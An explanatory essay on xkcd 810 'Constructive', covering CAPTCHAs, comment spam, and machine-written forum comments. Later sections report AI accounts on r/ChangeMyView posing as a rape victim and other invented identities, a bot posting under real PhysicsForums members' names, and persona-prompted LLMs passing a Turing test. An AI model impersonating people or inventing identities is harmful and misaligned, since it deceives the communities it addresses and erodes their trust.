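# xkcd 810, "Constructive": the comic about spambots that write helpful comments

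## The strip and the spam problem it answered

xkcd's *Constructive*, number 810 in the series, is a four-panel comic strip about a website that tries to stop spam by asking every newcomer for helpful comments. Randall Munroe published it on Monday 25 October 2010, the date under which an online index of xkcd strips lists it. The joke bears at least three readings: that a helpful comment is welcome whoever wrote it, that Munroe foresaw machine text nobody can tell from a person's, and that a test of behaviour proves very little.

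xkcd is a webcomic about science, mathematics and technology, with plain stick figures for characters. The fan-run wiki Explain xkcd dates its first strips to September 2005, and new ones appear every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. On the comic's own site Munroe describes himself as a physics graduate who worked on robots at NASA's Langley Research Center before he started xkcd.

### The four panels

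The strip is a conversation between two stick figures, whom fans call Cueball and Megan. In the first panel, Cueball says, "Spammers are breaking traditional Captchas with AI, so I've built a new system." Users of the system must rate each comment in a set as "Constructive" or "Not constructive". In the second panel, he adds that they must then reply with comments of their own, which other users will rate later. Megan asks what he will do "when spammers train their bots to make automated constructive and helpful comments." In the last panel, Cueball answers, "Mission. Fucking. Accomplished."

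Cueball wants good comments, so a bot that writes them is no longer a nuisance to him. Megan assumes instead that he wants to keep programs out.

Every xkcd strip also has a title text, an extra line that appears when a reader holds the pointer over the picture. In this one somebody, presumably Megan, raises a second objection by asking about all the people who can't join because they are "terrible at making helpful and constructive co-- ... oh." The speaker breaks off on realizing that the rule would keep out unhelpful people as well as unhelpful programs, and that Cueball would be glad to lose both. The fan commentary beside the strip's transcript in Hugging Face's *Golden Hammer*, a file of xkcd scripts, gives a gentler reading, in which such people would have to learn to write helpful comments and could then join.

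### Spambots, CAPTCHAs and the Turing test

A spambot is a program that automatically posts unwanted messages, usually to advertise or plant links. A CAPTCHA is an automatic test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Websites put one in front of a registration form or comment box to keep spambots out. In 2010 it was usually a picture of warped letters that the visitor had to read and type. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the CAPTCHA, according to *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2019), a draft from the web standards body W3C. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test, to Tell Computers and Humans Apart".

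The Turing test in that name is Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its conversation. A questioner puts written questions to a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the questioner can't tell which is which. A CAPTCHA is also meant to tell people from computers, but a computer does the judging, by setting a puzzle and marking the answer. This is why CAPTCHAs are commonly called "reverse Turing tests". The reporter Brian Krebs used the phrase in Krebs on Security (2010), and one of his readers, Martijn Grooten, explained it this way in a comment. CAPTCHA's inventors avoided the phrase because other people had already used it for a game in which both players pretend to be a computer.

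### Comment spam around 2010

Most comment spam was meant to place a link on a page, not to persuade readers. The Week's *11 spam comments that look like drunk thesauruses* explains that spammers generally wanted these links because Google ranks a site higher when many other pages link to it. The rest of the comment only had to look plausible enough to stay up. It also had to vary from blog to blog, because filters began to catch repeated text.

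The volume of spam was a burden even for sites with filters. The science writer Chris Mooney had to search his blog's spam folder by hand for real comments filtered by mistake, and about one item in fifty was real. In *High Quality Spam*, Mooney (2010) estimated that this might come to 20 real comments a day, which implies roughly a thousand items a day to check. He also noticed that the spam was occasionally funny, or even moving.

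A few weeks after the strip, Gordon's Notes (2010), a personal blog, recorded a spam comment that was "almost a relevant comment". A person had written the text, and software had only chosen where to post it. The blogger called this a bit of a milestone and recalled that the novelist Charles Stross and others had speculated that spambot wars would give rise to real AI. The post's list of links included *Constructive*.

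### How spammers got past the puzzles

Cueball blames AI for the broken CAPTCHAs. The best evidence on this from 2010 is *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010), a study that appeared two months before the strip. The researchers bought a copy of XRumer, a well-known forum-spamming program, for $540 and tested it. Its October 2008 version could solve the default CAPTCHAs of several major message-board packages. Developers changed their puzzles in response, and by 2010 XRumer could solve the default CAPTCHA of only one of the major packages. The researchers also tested a program that targeted reCaptcha, a popular CAPTCHA service. It solved 30 per cent of images from early 2008 and 18 per cent of images from late 2009, while people solved 75 to 90 per cent. Soon afterwards reCaptcha changed its images again.

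Solving the puzzles with software could also cost more than hiring people. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a spammer would have to use a $10,000 solver with 30 per cent accuracy about 65 million times before it became cheaper than paying people 50 cents per thousand puzzles, and a site could change its puzzles long before then. The owner of one solving service told them that he had tried automation and that it was "a big waste of time".

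So the trade had moved to human labour. In 2006 the going rate for a thousand solved CAPTCHAs was around $10; by 2010 some services charged $1. Three weeks after the strip, Krebs on Security profiled one of these services, Captchabot, whose workers earned pennies per hour. Its owner said that his own software solved the easy puzzles and workers handled only the rest. He said customers used the service for "legal Webspam, like blog comments". XRumer had gained a built-in connection to Captchabot the year before.

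Cueball's opening line therefore described the smaller part of the problem. A reader of *Constructive Blog Comments*, an Outside the Beltway post sharing the strip, made the same point, saying he had thought spammers were paying people to break CAPTCHAs en masse. Cueball's premise became more accurate over time. By 2019, W3C was warning that computer algorithms, some of them simple, could crack most traditional types of CAPTCHA.

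Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* describes a CAPTCHA as a way to make access require a small amount of human attention. The price of paid solving had fallen to $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, or a tenth of a cent each. Cueball's system would presumably raise that price, since a hired worker would have to read several comments and write something apt, which takes much longer than copying a few letters. It would not keep hired workers out, and nothing in the strip suggests that Cueball would want it to.

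### The comment test

Cueball's system, the comment test, works in three steps:

1. The newcomer reads a slate of other people's comments and marks each one as constructive or not constructive.
2. The newcomer writes comments in reply.
3. Other users later mark those comments in the same way.

Cueball's system is in one respect closer to Turing's test than an ordinary CAPTCHA is, because people judge written words. But the users who rate the comments decide only whether each one is constructive, while Turing's questioner had to decide which of two respondents was the machine.

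Four panels leave little room for engineering, and Munroe didn't say how the parts would work. Any answer has to be inference.

A newcomer could pass step 1 by rating comments at random, unless the site already has some of the right answers. reCaptcha had a method that would work here. Each of its puzzles paired a control word, whose answer was already on file, with a word that hadn't been deciphered. It graded the visitor on the control word and collected the other answer as data. A comment test could likewise mix comments on which many users had already agreed with comments that nobody had rated. Somebody, probably the site's owner, would still have to supply the answers for the first set of comments.

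It is also unclear what happens to a comment that fails. The title text refers to people who "won't be able to join the community", so the writer presumably loses the chance to join as well as the comment. Raters have to see a comment to judge it, though, and Cueball says only that they do this "later". If the site publishes the comment before then, any spam in it is already visible. A site could prevent this by hiding new comments from general view, or at least disabling their links, until enough users had rated them.

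One rating is not enough, since the rater might be careless or might be the spammer's second account. Deciding how many are enough is a statistical problem, and Munroe had publicly explained a solution the year before.

### Munroe's earlier work on the problem

In October 2009 the discussion site Reddit introduced a new way of ordering comments, called "best". Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) confirms that Munroe explained it in a guest post on Reddit's blog. The mathematics comes from a 1927 result by Edwin B. Wilson, which the article *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* had already applied to online votes.

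Reddit's older "top" order put the comments with the highest scores first. That favoured whoever had posted early, as *New “Best” comment sorting system*, an announcement on the forum Less Wrong, points out, because early comments had more time and more readers in which to gather votes. The "best" order treats the votes so far as a sample and asks a more cautious question. Given these votes, what is the lowest share of approval that the comment is 95 per cent likely to have in the long run? With *p* for the share of positive votes so far, *n* for the number of votes, and *z* for a constant that sets the level of confidence (about 1.645 for 95 per cent), the answer is

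(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4*n*)/*n*]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Munroe's own examples show the formula's effect. A comment with one vote for it and none against has 100% approval but scores only 0.27, because one vote is so little evidence. A comment with ten votes for and one against scores 0.68, so it ranks above a comment with forty for and twenty against, which scores 0.56. A wrong ranking soon corrects itself, because comments near the top get more readers and so more votes.

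This is again inference, but if the formula were applied to the comment test, Cueball would not need to fix the number of raters in advance. He could admit a newcomer once the cautious estimate passed some threshold, though this would not help if the spammer controlled the raters. Passing a threshold of 50 per cent would take three "constructive" marks in a row, and passing 80 per cent would take eleven.

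By early 2008 about 250 people were using xkcd's chat channel, and Munroe thought that its size was ruining it. In a post on the comic's blog, xkcd (2008), he discussed the usual remedies. He disliked vetting people before they could speak, because it led to quarrels over who did the vetting, and he disliked the elitism that develops around appointed moderators. He said that having users moderate one another worked "to great effect on comment threads", but thought it a poor fit for live chat. The strip's comment test looks like a combination of two of these remedies, an entry requirement that is judged by other users.

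Munroe had a different idea for the chat channel, which was to let people say only things that nobody had said there before. A friend known as zigdon wrote the program, which they called ROBOT9000. It compared each new line with two years of logs, about two million lines, ignoring punctuation, capital letters and nicknames. Anyone who repeated an earlier line was muted for two seconds. Each further offence quadrupled the penalty, so a sixth would mute someone for about half an hour, and the penalty halved every six hours. After a couple of weeks with around 60 regular chatters, he reported good conversation between relative strangers and very little noise.

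The rule was easy to cheat, as Munroe admitted, because adding random letters to a repeated line made it count as new. He answered that anyone who did this had no reason to be in the channel, and that a human banned those who persisted. Readers on the community site MetaFilter also objected in *Signal vs Noise, Bot Enforced* (2008) that ROBOT9000 punished shared phrases, which are one of the main ways a community holds together. Another reader there had noticed a definite improvement in the conversation. The image board 4chan adopted the program too. The comments under Munroe's own post fared worse, and one now combines a remark about Mercedes and electric cars with the words "Chicago website design".

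On 6 October 2010, the same month as the strip, Munroe published a map of online communities whose listed data sources include Akismet, a service that filters comment spam. He also drew other strips about CAPTCHAs, including *Self Driving*; *A New CAPTCHA Approach*, which asks visitors whether a sad scene in a children's film made them feel sad and tells bots not to lie; and *Machine Learning Captcha* (2019), which asks people to click on the places where they would hide from a robot uprising.

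## The view that a helpful comment is welcome whoever wrote it

Cueball's punchline assumes that helpful comments are welcome on a forum, whoever writes them. Owners of comment sections use CAPTCHAs because most of what programs post is rubbish. But a CAPTCHA checks only whether the commenter is human, which is a poor proxy for whether the comment is worth reading. The solvers hired in 2010 were human, and the comments they let through were still spam. A CAPTCHA would also block a program that posted useful comments. In the comment test, users rate one another's comments, so they judge the comments directly.

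Cueball's comment test also makes spammers' work useful to the forum. A program that reads warped letters is no use to it, but a bot can pass this test only by writing comments that other users find constructive. Improving the bot therefore improves the comments, and Cueball benefits even when spammers succeed.

### The CAPTCHA inventors' argument

CAPTCHA's inventors had made half of this argument six years earlier. Von Ahn, Blum and Langford (2004) compared CAPTCHAs with cryptography in *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*. Some ciphers are safe only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. A CAPTCHA depends in the same way on a problem that AI researchers haven't solved, and an attacker who wants millions of free email accounts has to solve it first. They called this a "win-win situation" because either the test holds and a site can tell people from programs,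 or somebody breaks it and solves a useful problem in AI.

Two researchers, Malik and Mori, had written a program that passed Yahoo's CAPTCHA more than 80 per cent of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues used this as their example and counted it as significant progress in text recognition. The progress helped computer science, but it left Yahoo with weaker protection against bots.

In the strip, the site under attack itself benefits when a bot passes the comment test, but only because it can use the helpful comments that the bot must write to pass. The inventors of the CAPTCHA wanted a test based on understanding or generating text, partly for people who can neither see pictures nor hear sounds, and they listed it as an important open problem. Cueball's system is such a test, but it gives up the automatic marking that was the point of a CAPTCHA.

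Another of their examples shows where the argument fails. In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote in it. Those two schools each got more than 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000. A comment may be good whoever wrote it, but a vote is worth counting only if somebody holds the opinion it expresses. The comment test relies on votes, so Cueball has to care who rates the comments even if he is right not to care who writes them.

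### Readers who took Cueball's side

When the strip was new, Hollingsworth, in *appropriate comic*, recommended it to a forum on permaculture, a school of farm and garden design that imitates natural ecosystems. Hollingsworth did so because the strip treats spammers "from an ecosystem perspective, in which the problem is the solution". The last phrase is a permaculture maxim. The replies didn't develop the idea and soon turned to maths jokes. The fan commentary's gentler reading of the title text applies the same idea to unhelpful people.

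Years later, users of Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run forums, discussed the comment test as a practical proposal. One thought it "not that bad of an idea" for dealing with forum bots, if anyone could get the humans to cooperate. Another replied that upvotes on Reddit and Stack Exchange were already supposed to do this, but that bots and people gaming the votes had spoiled them. A third doubted that users would reward constructive comments, and expected them to reward whatever immediately appealed to them. Somebody also raised the Slashdot problem, asking what would happen if a spammer built bots to do the rating.

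### The objection that people come for other people

The usual answer to Cueball is that people join a forum to talk to other people. Part of this objection is about evidence. If someone writes that a school has treated her child well, the comment is useful only if she has a child there.

In 2024 Meta was testing a chatbot that replied in Facebook groups when a question went unanswered for an hour. In one education group it claimed to have a child in a New York programme for gifted pupils. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities*, called this inexcusable. A rater who saw only the text might well have marked the reply as constructive.

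### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The largest test of the objection took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members didn't know they were taking part. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a comment changes someone's mind, that person awards it a "delta", so the forum already had a way of rating comments by their effect.

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView without disclosing that AI had written them. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions, which differed in what the LLM had to work with. The LLMs then wrote 16 drafts, and another LLM chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content, and it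 was posted after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

| Condition | What the LLM had to work with | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% |
| Personalization | The post, plus guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts | 18% |
| Community Aligned | Training on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human baseline | – | 3% |

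These figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts in the summary, because the team discarded every post that somebody later deleted. Even so, the gap between the bots and the human baseline is wide, and the bots pass if comments are judged by how other users respond to them. The accounts also gathered more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, and the team reported that no user ever suggested that AI was involved.

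Sources differ on the number of comments. The moderators released an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?* An earlier article on the news site 404 Media, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, reported more than 1,700.

Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the bots' comments in the archive claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession or an ethnic group, and that 65 per cent appealed to personal experience. The identities and experiences were all invented. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers had read every comment before it was posted.

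The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Reddit suspended the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university had given the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended the work, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. It later said the results would not be published.

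Members wrote about 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement, many of them about trust. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether the forum could still function if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Some Retraction Watch readers took the opposite view. One asked why it mattered that an AI had written the words if they had an effect, since everyone on the forum used a pseudonym anyway.

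### How much of the anger was about deception

Cueball's defenders can fairly reply that the bots in the Zurich case lied. The moderator who spoke to Retraction Watch objected that the accounts had impersonated people and that the researchers hadn't asked first. He added that the forum was happy to help researchers who did ask, and pointed to a list of earlier studies. Ho (2025) reported that the forum's rule was against undisclosed AI content. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, called the comments "unrequested and undisclosed", which is a complaint about how they were posted rather than their quality.

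Another Retraction Watch reader wrote that being open to persuasion depended on feeling that they were talking to a person, and that an LLM's "single Black parent" might be just remixed stereotypes. A label would remove the lie, but this reader would still have no reason to be persuaded.

Deception was also central to the PhysicsForums case, but the comments there were bad as well. In early 2025 two bloggers showed that somebody had added AI-written posts to the archive of PhysicsForums, a science discussion site founded in 2001, under the names of old members. The site numbers its posts in order, so a post with a recent number and an old date must have been added later. The bloggers used this to estimate that there were 115,000 such posts, under at least 110 names. One member had written 74 posts by 2019, but his profile now listed 2,891, in which he claimed at different times to be a biologist,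 a structural engineer and a hiring manager at a chemical plant.

The site's founder, Greg Bernhardt, told the bloggers that the posts came from an internal test of a bot for threads that had gone a year or more without a reply, and that the answers had not been good enough. One answer, posted under his own name, denied that 0.999… equals 1. The comment test would presumably have rejected many of these posts, so the case is little evidence about good comments from machines. But the bot also attributed statements to members who had never agreed to make them, a harm that no rating would detect.

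When pines-demon raised the matter on the site in *Allegations of AI misuse in PF*, one member wondered about having a "zombie" double in the old threads. Members then posted pictures of their favourite xkcd strips, but none of them mentioned *Constructive* by name or number.

### Hacker News and honest machine comments

Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, is a harder case for Cueball's view because it bans generated and AI-edited comments even when nobody is deceived. AIToolly (2026) dates the rule to 11 March 2026. The site's guidelines explain that "HN is for conversation between humans." The rule doesn't mention quality, and it makes no exception for comments that disclose the use of AI.

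The ban was older than the formal guideline. Some months earlier, the site's moderator, dang, had written that generated comments had never been allowed, even long before ChatGPT. He had been reluctant to add the ban to the guidelines because the area was changing quickly and users were coping well without it. Within about a day, usefulposter's thread on the change, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments*, had 4,102 points and 1,582 comments.

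One reply, *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, makes Cueball's argument but doesn't mention the strip, so the connection is an inference. It argues that dismissing an insightful comment because of its source is a fallacy, and that the real problem is shallow comments, which the site's other rules already cover. It adds that the ban is unenforceable and hurts people who think well but write English badly.

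Supporters of the rule had two arguments that went beyond sentiment. The first was that a comment used to take longer to write than to read, so posting one showed that somebody cared. With an LLM, the reader may put in more work than the writer, and a helpful tone no longer shows that anyone cared. The second came from a user who skimmed about a hundred comments a day to learn what informed people were thinking. Machine comments were useless for this, however good they were, because the opinions in them might not be anyone's.

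This second argument seems to apply to me-too replies and expert answers alike, and it is the strongest point against judging content alone. But it has limits, because someone who wants to know why a program crashes needs an answer that works, and can test it. Forums do both jobs and may reasonably weigh them differently. The forum LessWrong, for example, accepts AI-written text that meets its quality standards, and accepts weaker text if the user labels it and sets it apart.

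### Trials with labelled bots

A fair test of Cueball's claim would need a forum that had agreed to it and bots that were labeled as bots. People would have to rate the bots' comments on the same scale as everyone else's, and in the same threads. The test would also have to track whether the human members stay and keep writing to one another, because good ratings alone wouldn't settle the question.

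Small trials have tested parts of this view. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an account that introduced itself as an AI and posted fact-checks under YouTube videos about diets and the "manosphere". YouTube removed many of its first comments, probably as spam. Some later comments started real discussions, but one user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. The trial did not compare the AI's comments with human ones.

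A different group at the University of Zurich ran a much better controlled study, with people who knew they were in an experiment. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, put strangers into groups of four or five to discuss AI in healthcare for ten minutes. Three times in each discussion, a bot raised an argument that nobody had mentioned yet, from a list based on a survey of 66 experts. In the second experiment, which had 2,611 participants, some groups saw the bot as "Alex (AI Moderator)" and others as "Alex (Moderator)". Groups produced an average of 15.4 distinct arguments without the bot, 16.6 when it was labelled as AI, and 17.4 when it was not. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

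That result supports Cueball's view, but the same participants felt they had less chance to take part when the bot was there, whatever its label. The first experiment found no such effect. Spending ten minutes among strangers is also very different from taking part in a forum where people know one another.

The closest thing to a full trial is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note widely only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting LLMs write notes too, while leaving all the rating to humans. X accepted the first AI note writer in September 2025.

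Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, don't cite the strip, but what they describe is remarkably like the comment test with the bots invited in. A new AI writer has to submit 50 notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and likely helpfulness. After that, volunteers see its notes with a label that identifies them as AI-generated, and their ratings decide how much more it may write. The measure is a "hit rate":

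(helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

A writer with a hit rate of 10 per cent may post up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may post up to 500. Human writers average a hit rate of about 1.4 per cent, based on the rates in the paper. Of the 65 AI accounts that started the entry process, 32 published at least one note.

In June 2026, a single AI writer run by X's own team produced 52 per cent of all the notes that X showed widely. Li and Bakker at MIT ran a separate AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that raters of every political leaning rated the writer's 1,614 notes higher on average than human notes. X showed 13 per cent of the AI notes widely, against 18 per cent of the human notes, but the AI notes had usually gone up later and so collected fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged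 every note on a post, the AI notes still scored higher.

The strip leaves out the work of reading and rating every comment. Bots can write far more than volunteers can read, even if all of it is constructive, so the system has quotas, and a program withdraws the X team's notes when early ratings look poor.

Community Notes suits Cueball's view well, because people reading a correction want a fact and a source and rarely want to get to know the person who wrote it. The site has little of the conversation that Hacker News set out to protect. Miller and colleagues suggest that volunteers may be more likely to stay if the notes they rate are displayed, but the study didn't measure this.

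## The view that the strip foretold today's AI-written text

When Munroe drew *Constructive*, no program could read a blog post and write a sensible reply to it. LLMs now do this easily, and spammers use them, so Megan's question about what Cueball will do "when" spammers train helpful bots is easy to read as a prediction. At least one blogger connected the strip with the future of AI within weeks of its publication.

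### Who has read it that way

The earliest documented case is the Gordon's Notes post of November 2010. It was prompted by a spam comment on a post about God and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of aliens. The comment complimented the blogger on the "interesting questions", then advertised a Christian video event. The blogger took a day to recognize it as spam, and Google's filter missed it too. Gordon's Notes argued that spambots would have to become "specific, relevant, and constructive" before they could give rise to AI, and that they were getting closer. The post linked to the strip with the note "when spambots rule".

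In December 2010 a commenter who signed as Jonathon posted an "obligatory XKCD link" under *The case of the missing spamularity*, a Language Log post by the linguist Mark Liberman. Jonathon didn't name the strip, but he probably meant *Constructive*, because he went on to compare bulk spam with "really convincing spam comments". Another reader in the thread linked to a different xkcd strip, about the Turing test. Jonathon's point was that spammers still preferred quantity.

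In September 2012, a reader named Frans linked to *Constructive* in reply to Nisley's *Spammers vs. Turing Test*. Nisley had described a spam comment in fluent English that was nearly on topic, and had joked that spammers able to hold an intelligent conversation would be "provisionally human". Nisley already knew the strip, and answered that this is how we raise people, since those we train well tend to be more useful later.

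The clearest citation of the strip since ChatGPT's release dates from April 2026. In *Sneaky spam in conversational replies to blog posts*, the blogger Terence Eden showed how three fake comments had got past his filter. One reader commented that "we're getting closer to the reality of" xkcd 810, and added a winking face. The comment opens with a clumsy summary of Eden's post, apparently in parody of the spam.

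This view is thinly documented. Three of the four citations are single remarks in comment threads, and one of those may refer to another strip.

### Spam and AI before the strip

The idea also predates Munroe's comic. *The Email Killer*, a blog post from July 2008, pointed out that spam filters work because programs fail the Turing test, and expressed concern about what would happen when AI researchers succeeded. *The End of an Arms Race*, a web cartoon from March 2010, came closer. It argued that once spammers and filter makers both had true AI, nobody could tell spam from human writing, and the best possible filter would do nothing.

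Cueball would also let the bots' comments through, but because they were good. The cartoonist expected that whoever could afford the most bandwidth would control what people read online. Munroe added the entry rule, which requires spammers to post useful comments to get in. A similar idea had already appeared on Gordon's Notes, in the title of a 2009 post, as the question of whether comment spam was evolving "from parasite to symbiote".

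That winter, Brunton (2010) presented his essay on the history of spam, *Roar so wildly*, as a conversation with a chatbot he had modified for the purpose. He treated spam as a testing ground for new kinds of machine-driven language.

### Stross's Spamularity and Liberman's objection

Charles Stross made the fullest forecast of this kind on 22 December 2010, two months after the strip. His post discussed the "singularity", Vernor Vinge's idea that once AI matches people, it will very quickly far surpass them. Stross wrote that such an AI was likely to emerge from spam.

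Spammers write software that disguises advertisements as personal messages, and filter makers write software that tells the two apart. When one side improves, the other has to catch up, so the spammers are in effect trying to pass a Turing test set by the filter makers. Stross reasoned that this race leads towards AI that handles language, if such AI is possible at all. He called the result the Spamularity, a world in which most online discussion is advertising disguised as human conversation.

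Liberman objected that the spam he received wasn't improving. He quoted three comments from one program that had replaced ordinary words with bad synonyms, so that a man introducing himself as Frank wrote "my folk is frankfurter". Liberman said he would have given the program a C, "out of pity", if a student had submitted it in an undergraduate AI class 20 years earlier. He suspected that spammers earned more by spreading more copies than by writing better ones, and that the profitable improvements had little to do with sounding human.

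His readers extended the argument. One compared spam to fish that lay huge numbers of eggs, since offspring needn't be clever if there are a million of them. Another, Barry, noted that people were devising each new spam technique by hand. He thought a system that could invent its own techniques would be so hard to build that AI researchers would probably manage it before spammers did. A third, Thomas Westgard, predicted that people would call spam an "information service" once it was interesting and well targeted, a view close to Cueball's.

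Liberman was right about the following decade, and his explanation may also account for what came after it. In 2010, spammers had to choose between volume and quality because good text took a person time to write. They no longer have to choose, because an LLM can write a new, relevant comment for almost nothing.

Stross now uses "spamularity" to mean AI producing spam, although in 2010 the spam war was expected to produce the AI. Posting as cstross, he wrote in *THOUGHT FOR THE DAY* that we are getting the spamularity "instead of the singularity", and in *LLMs are spam generators* he declared that it had arrived. One developer replied that LLMs also help people summarize, research and brainstorm, so it was unfair to claim that they only produce spam.

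### Four claims in the strip

Read as a forecast, the strip contains four claims: AI breaks CAPTCHAs, bots write relevant and useful comments, spammers train those bots, and the forum is better off.

Cueball says that spammers are already using AI to break CAPTCHAs. This was mostly wrong in 2010, when hired people did most of the solving, but according to the W3C it became true within the decade. One of Eden's readers recalled, though, that conventional CAPTCHAs "kind of worked for most websites for a long time".

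The claim about comments has proved right about their relevance but only partly right about their usefulness. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Moderators Brace for a ChatGPT Spam Apocalypse*, the moderators of r/AskHistorians, a Reddit history forum, noticed ChatGPT answers in December 2022 that were "pretty easy to spot" because they were shallow and often false. By March 2023, the blog post *Spamcommentology* was describing comments that were plainly automated but clearly related to the posts above them.

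Another blogger had expected LLM-written spam comments to arrive sooner than they did. *The Commentaspamapocalypse Is Nigh!*, from February 2024, explains why the filter Akismet had worked so well on his blogs, where it missed about one spam comment every two months. Spambots posted the same generic messages on millions of sites, so the filter had usually encountered them before. A comment that an LLM writes for one post is new to the filter, and may also fool the blog's owner. His first example was a flattering summary of one of his articles, with a link to what looked like a scam site.

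Eden's three spam comments from 2026 were more elaborate. They appeared under a post about tracking friends' locations, three minutes apart and from three different email addresses. The first summarized the post. The second agreed, and compared location sharing to checking the promotions on a casino site, whose address it included. The third agreed with the second. Spam usually arrives as single comments, so Eden took the apparent conversation for a genuine one, and the casino address was easy to miss in the middle comment. When he reread the comments, he found they had very little content. They were relevant to the post but didn't help anyone.

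Comments on the programmers' site DEV Community may come closer to what Megan described. In *The Comments Got Good. That's How I Knew*, Parfenov says he became suspicious in 2026 because the replies to his article on AI models were so good. They quoted a phrase of his with approval, added a correct technical point, and then told an anecdote that often named a product. Four of the eight comments by other people that he analysed contained a plug. He then collected 1,366 comments by 346 accounts on 38 other articles.

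The wider sample supports Parfenov less well than he suggests, because only four accounts followed the whole pattern. He also emphasizes that 13 accounts used the phrase "exactly the kind of", which is ordinary English. He admits that he can't prove any single account is a bot, and some may belong to people who asked an LLM to improve their comments. If the comments are machine-written, they are useful comments with a payload attached. Megan doesn't mention a payload, but a spammer would have no reason to build the bot without one.

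The third claim was largely wrong. AI companies built general-purpose models for other reasons, and spammers adopted them, much as Barry had guessed. Spammers didn't need to train anything, since they could give ChatGPT or a freely available model a blog post and ask for a polite reply. By May 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher was complaining about companies that exist to automate posting LLM-written text for paying customers. The claim holds if "train" means only giving instructions to somebody else's model, but Stross's version, in which the spam war itself produces the AI, does not.

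The result for forums has mostly been bad. *Akismet means never having to say you're sorry* (2024) reported that AI-assisted spam had fewer grammatical mistakes, that there was "tons more of it", and that the comment section had never been so useless. Moderators also spend more time on plausible spam, because they have to read a relevant comment closely before they can reject it. In July 2025, Willison quoted Kyle Kingsbury on plausible LLM-written applications to join a small social network. Kingsbury wrote that he no longer knew how to run a community forum.

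Munroe's defenders can answer that none of these sites used the comment test. A blogger with a filter and an approval queue gives spammers a reason to look relevant, but not to be helpful. Cueball expects a good result only where users reward constructive comments and the site acts on their ratings. Community Notes, the closest working example, has had good results so far, but its volunteers judge short factual corrections.

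### Whether people can tell

Many readers who call the strip prophetic would presumably add a fifth claim, that nobody can now tell machine text from a person's. This claim isn't in the strip, where Megan's bots have to be helpful and Cueball wouldn't mind if everyone knew they were bots. But the claim is the strongest argument that the 2010 idea of a spambot is out of date, and researchers have tested it directly.

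For decades no program convincingly passed the Turing test, according to *Who are you?* (2026). Jones and Bergen reported the first systems to pass the standard form of the test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), having first released their results in 2025. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to choose the human. In total, 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, played 1,023 games that counted.

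Some of the LLMs received only basic instructions and background information. Others also received a persona, that of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table gives each program's win rate, how often the interrogator picked it as the human. A program that nobody could tell from a person would win about half the time.

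| Program | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona far more often than they chose the real person. Most made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. The few who typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions were the most accurate. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 15-minute conversations, using only Prolific participants. GPT-5 with the persona won 59 per cent of its games. LLaMa with the persona won 56 per cent, down from 65 per cent among Prolific participants in the shorter test, and ELIZA won 17 per cent, down from 27.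 The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but they still did no better than chance against either LLM.

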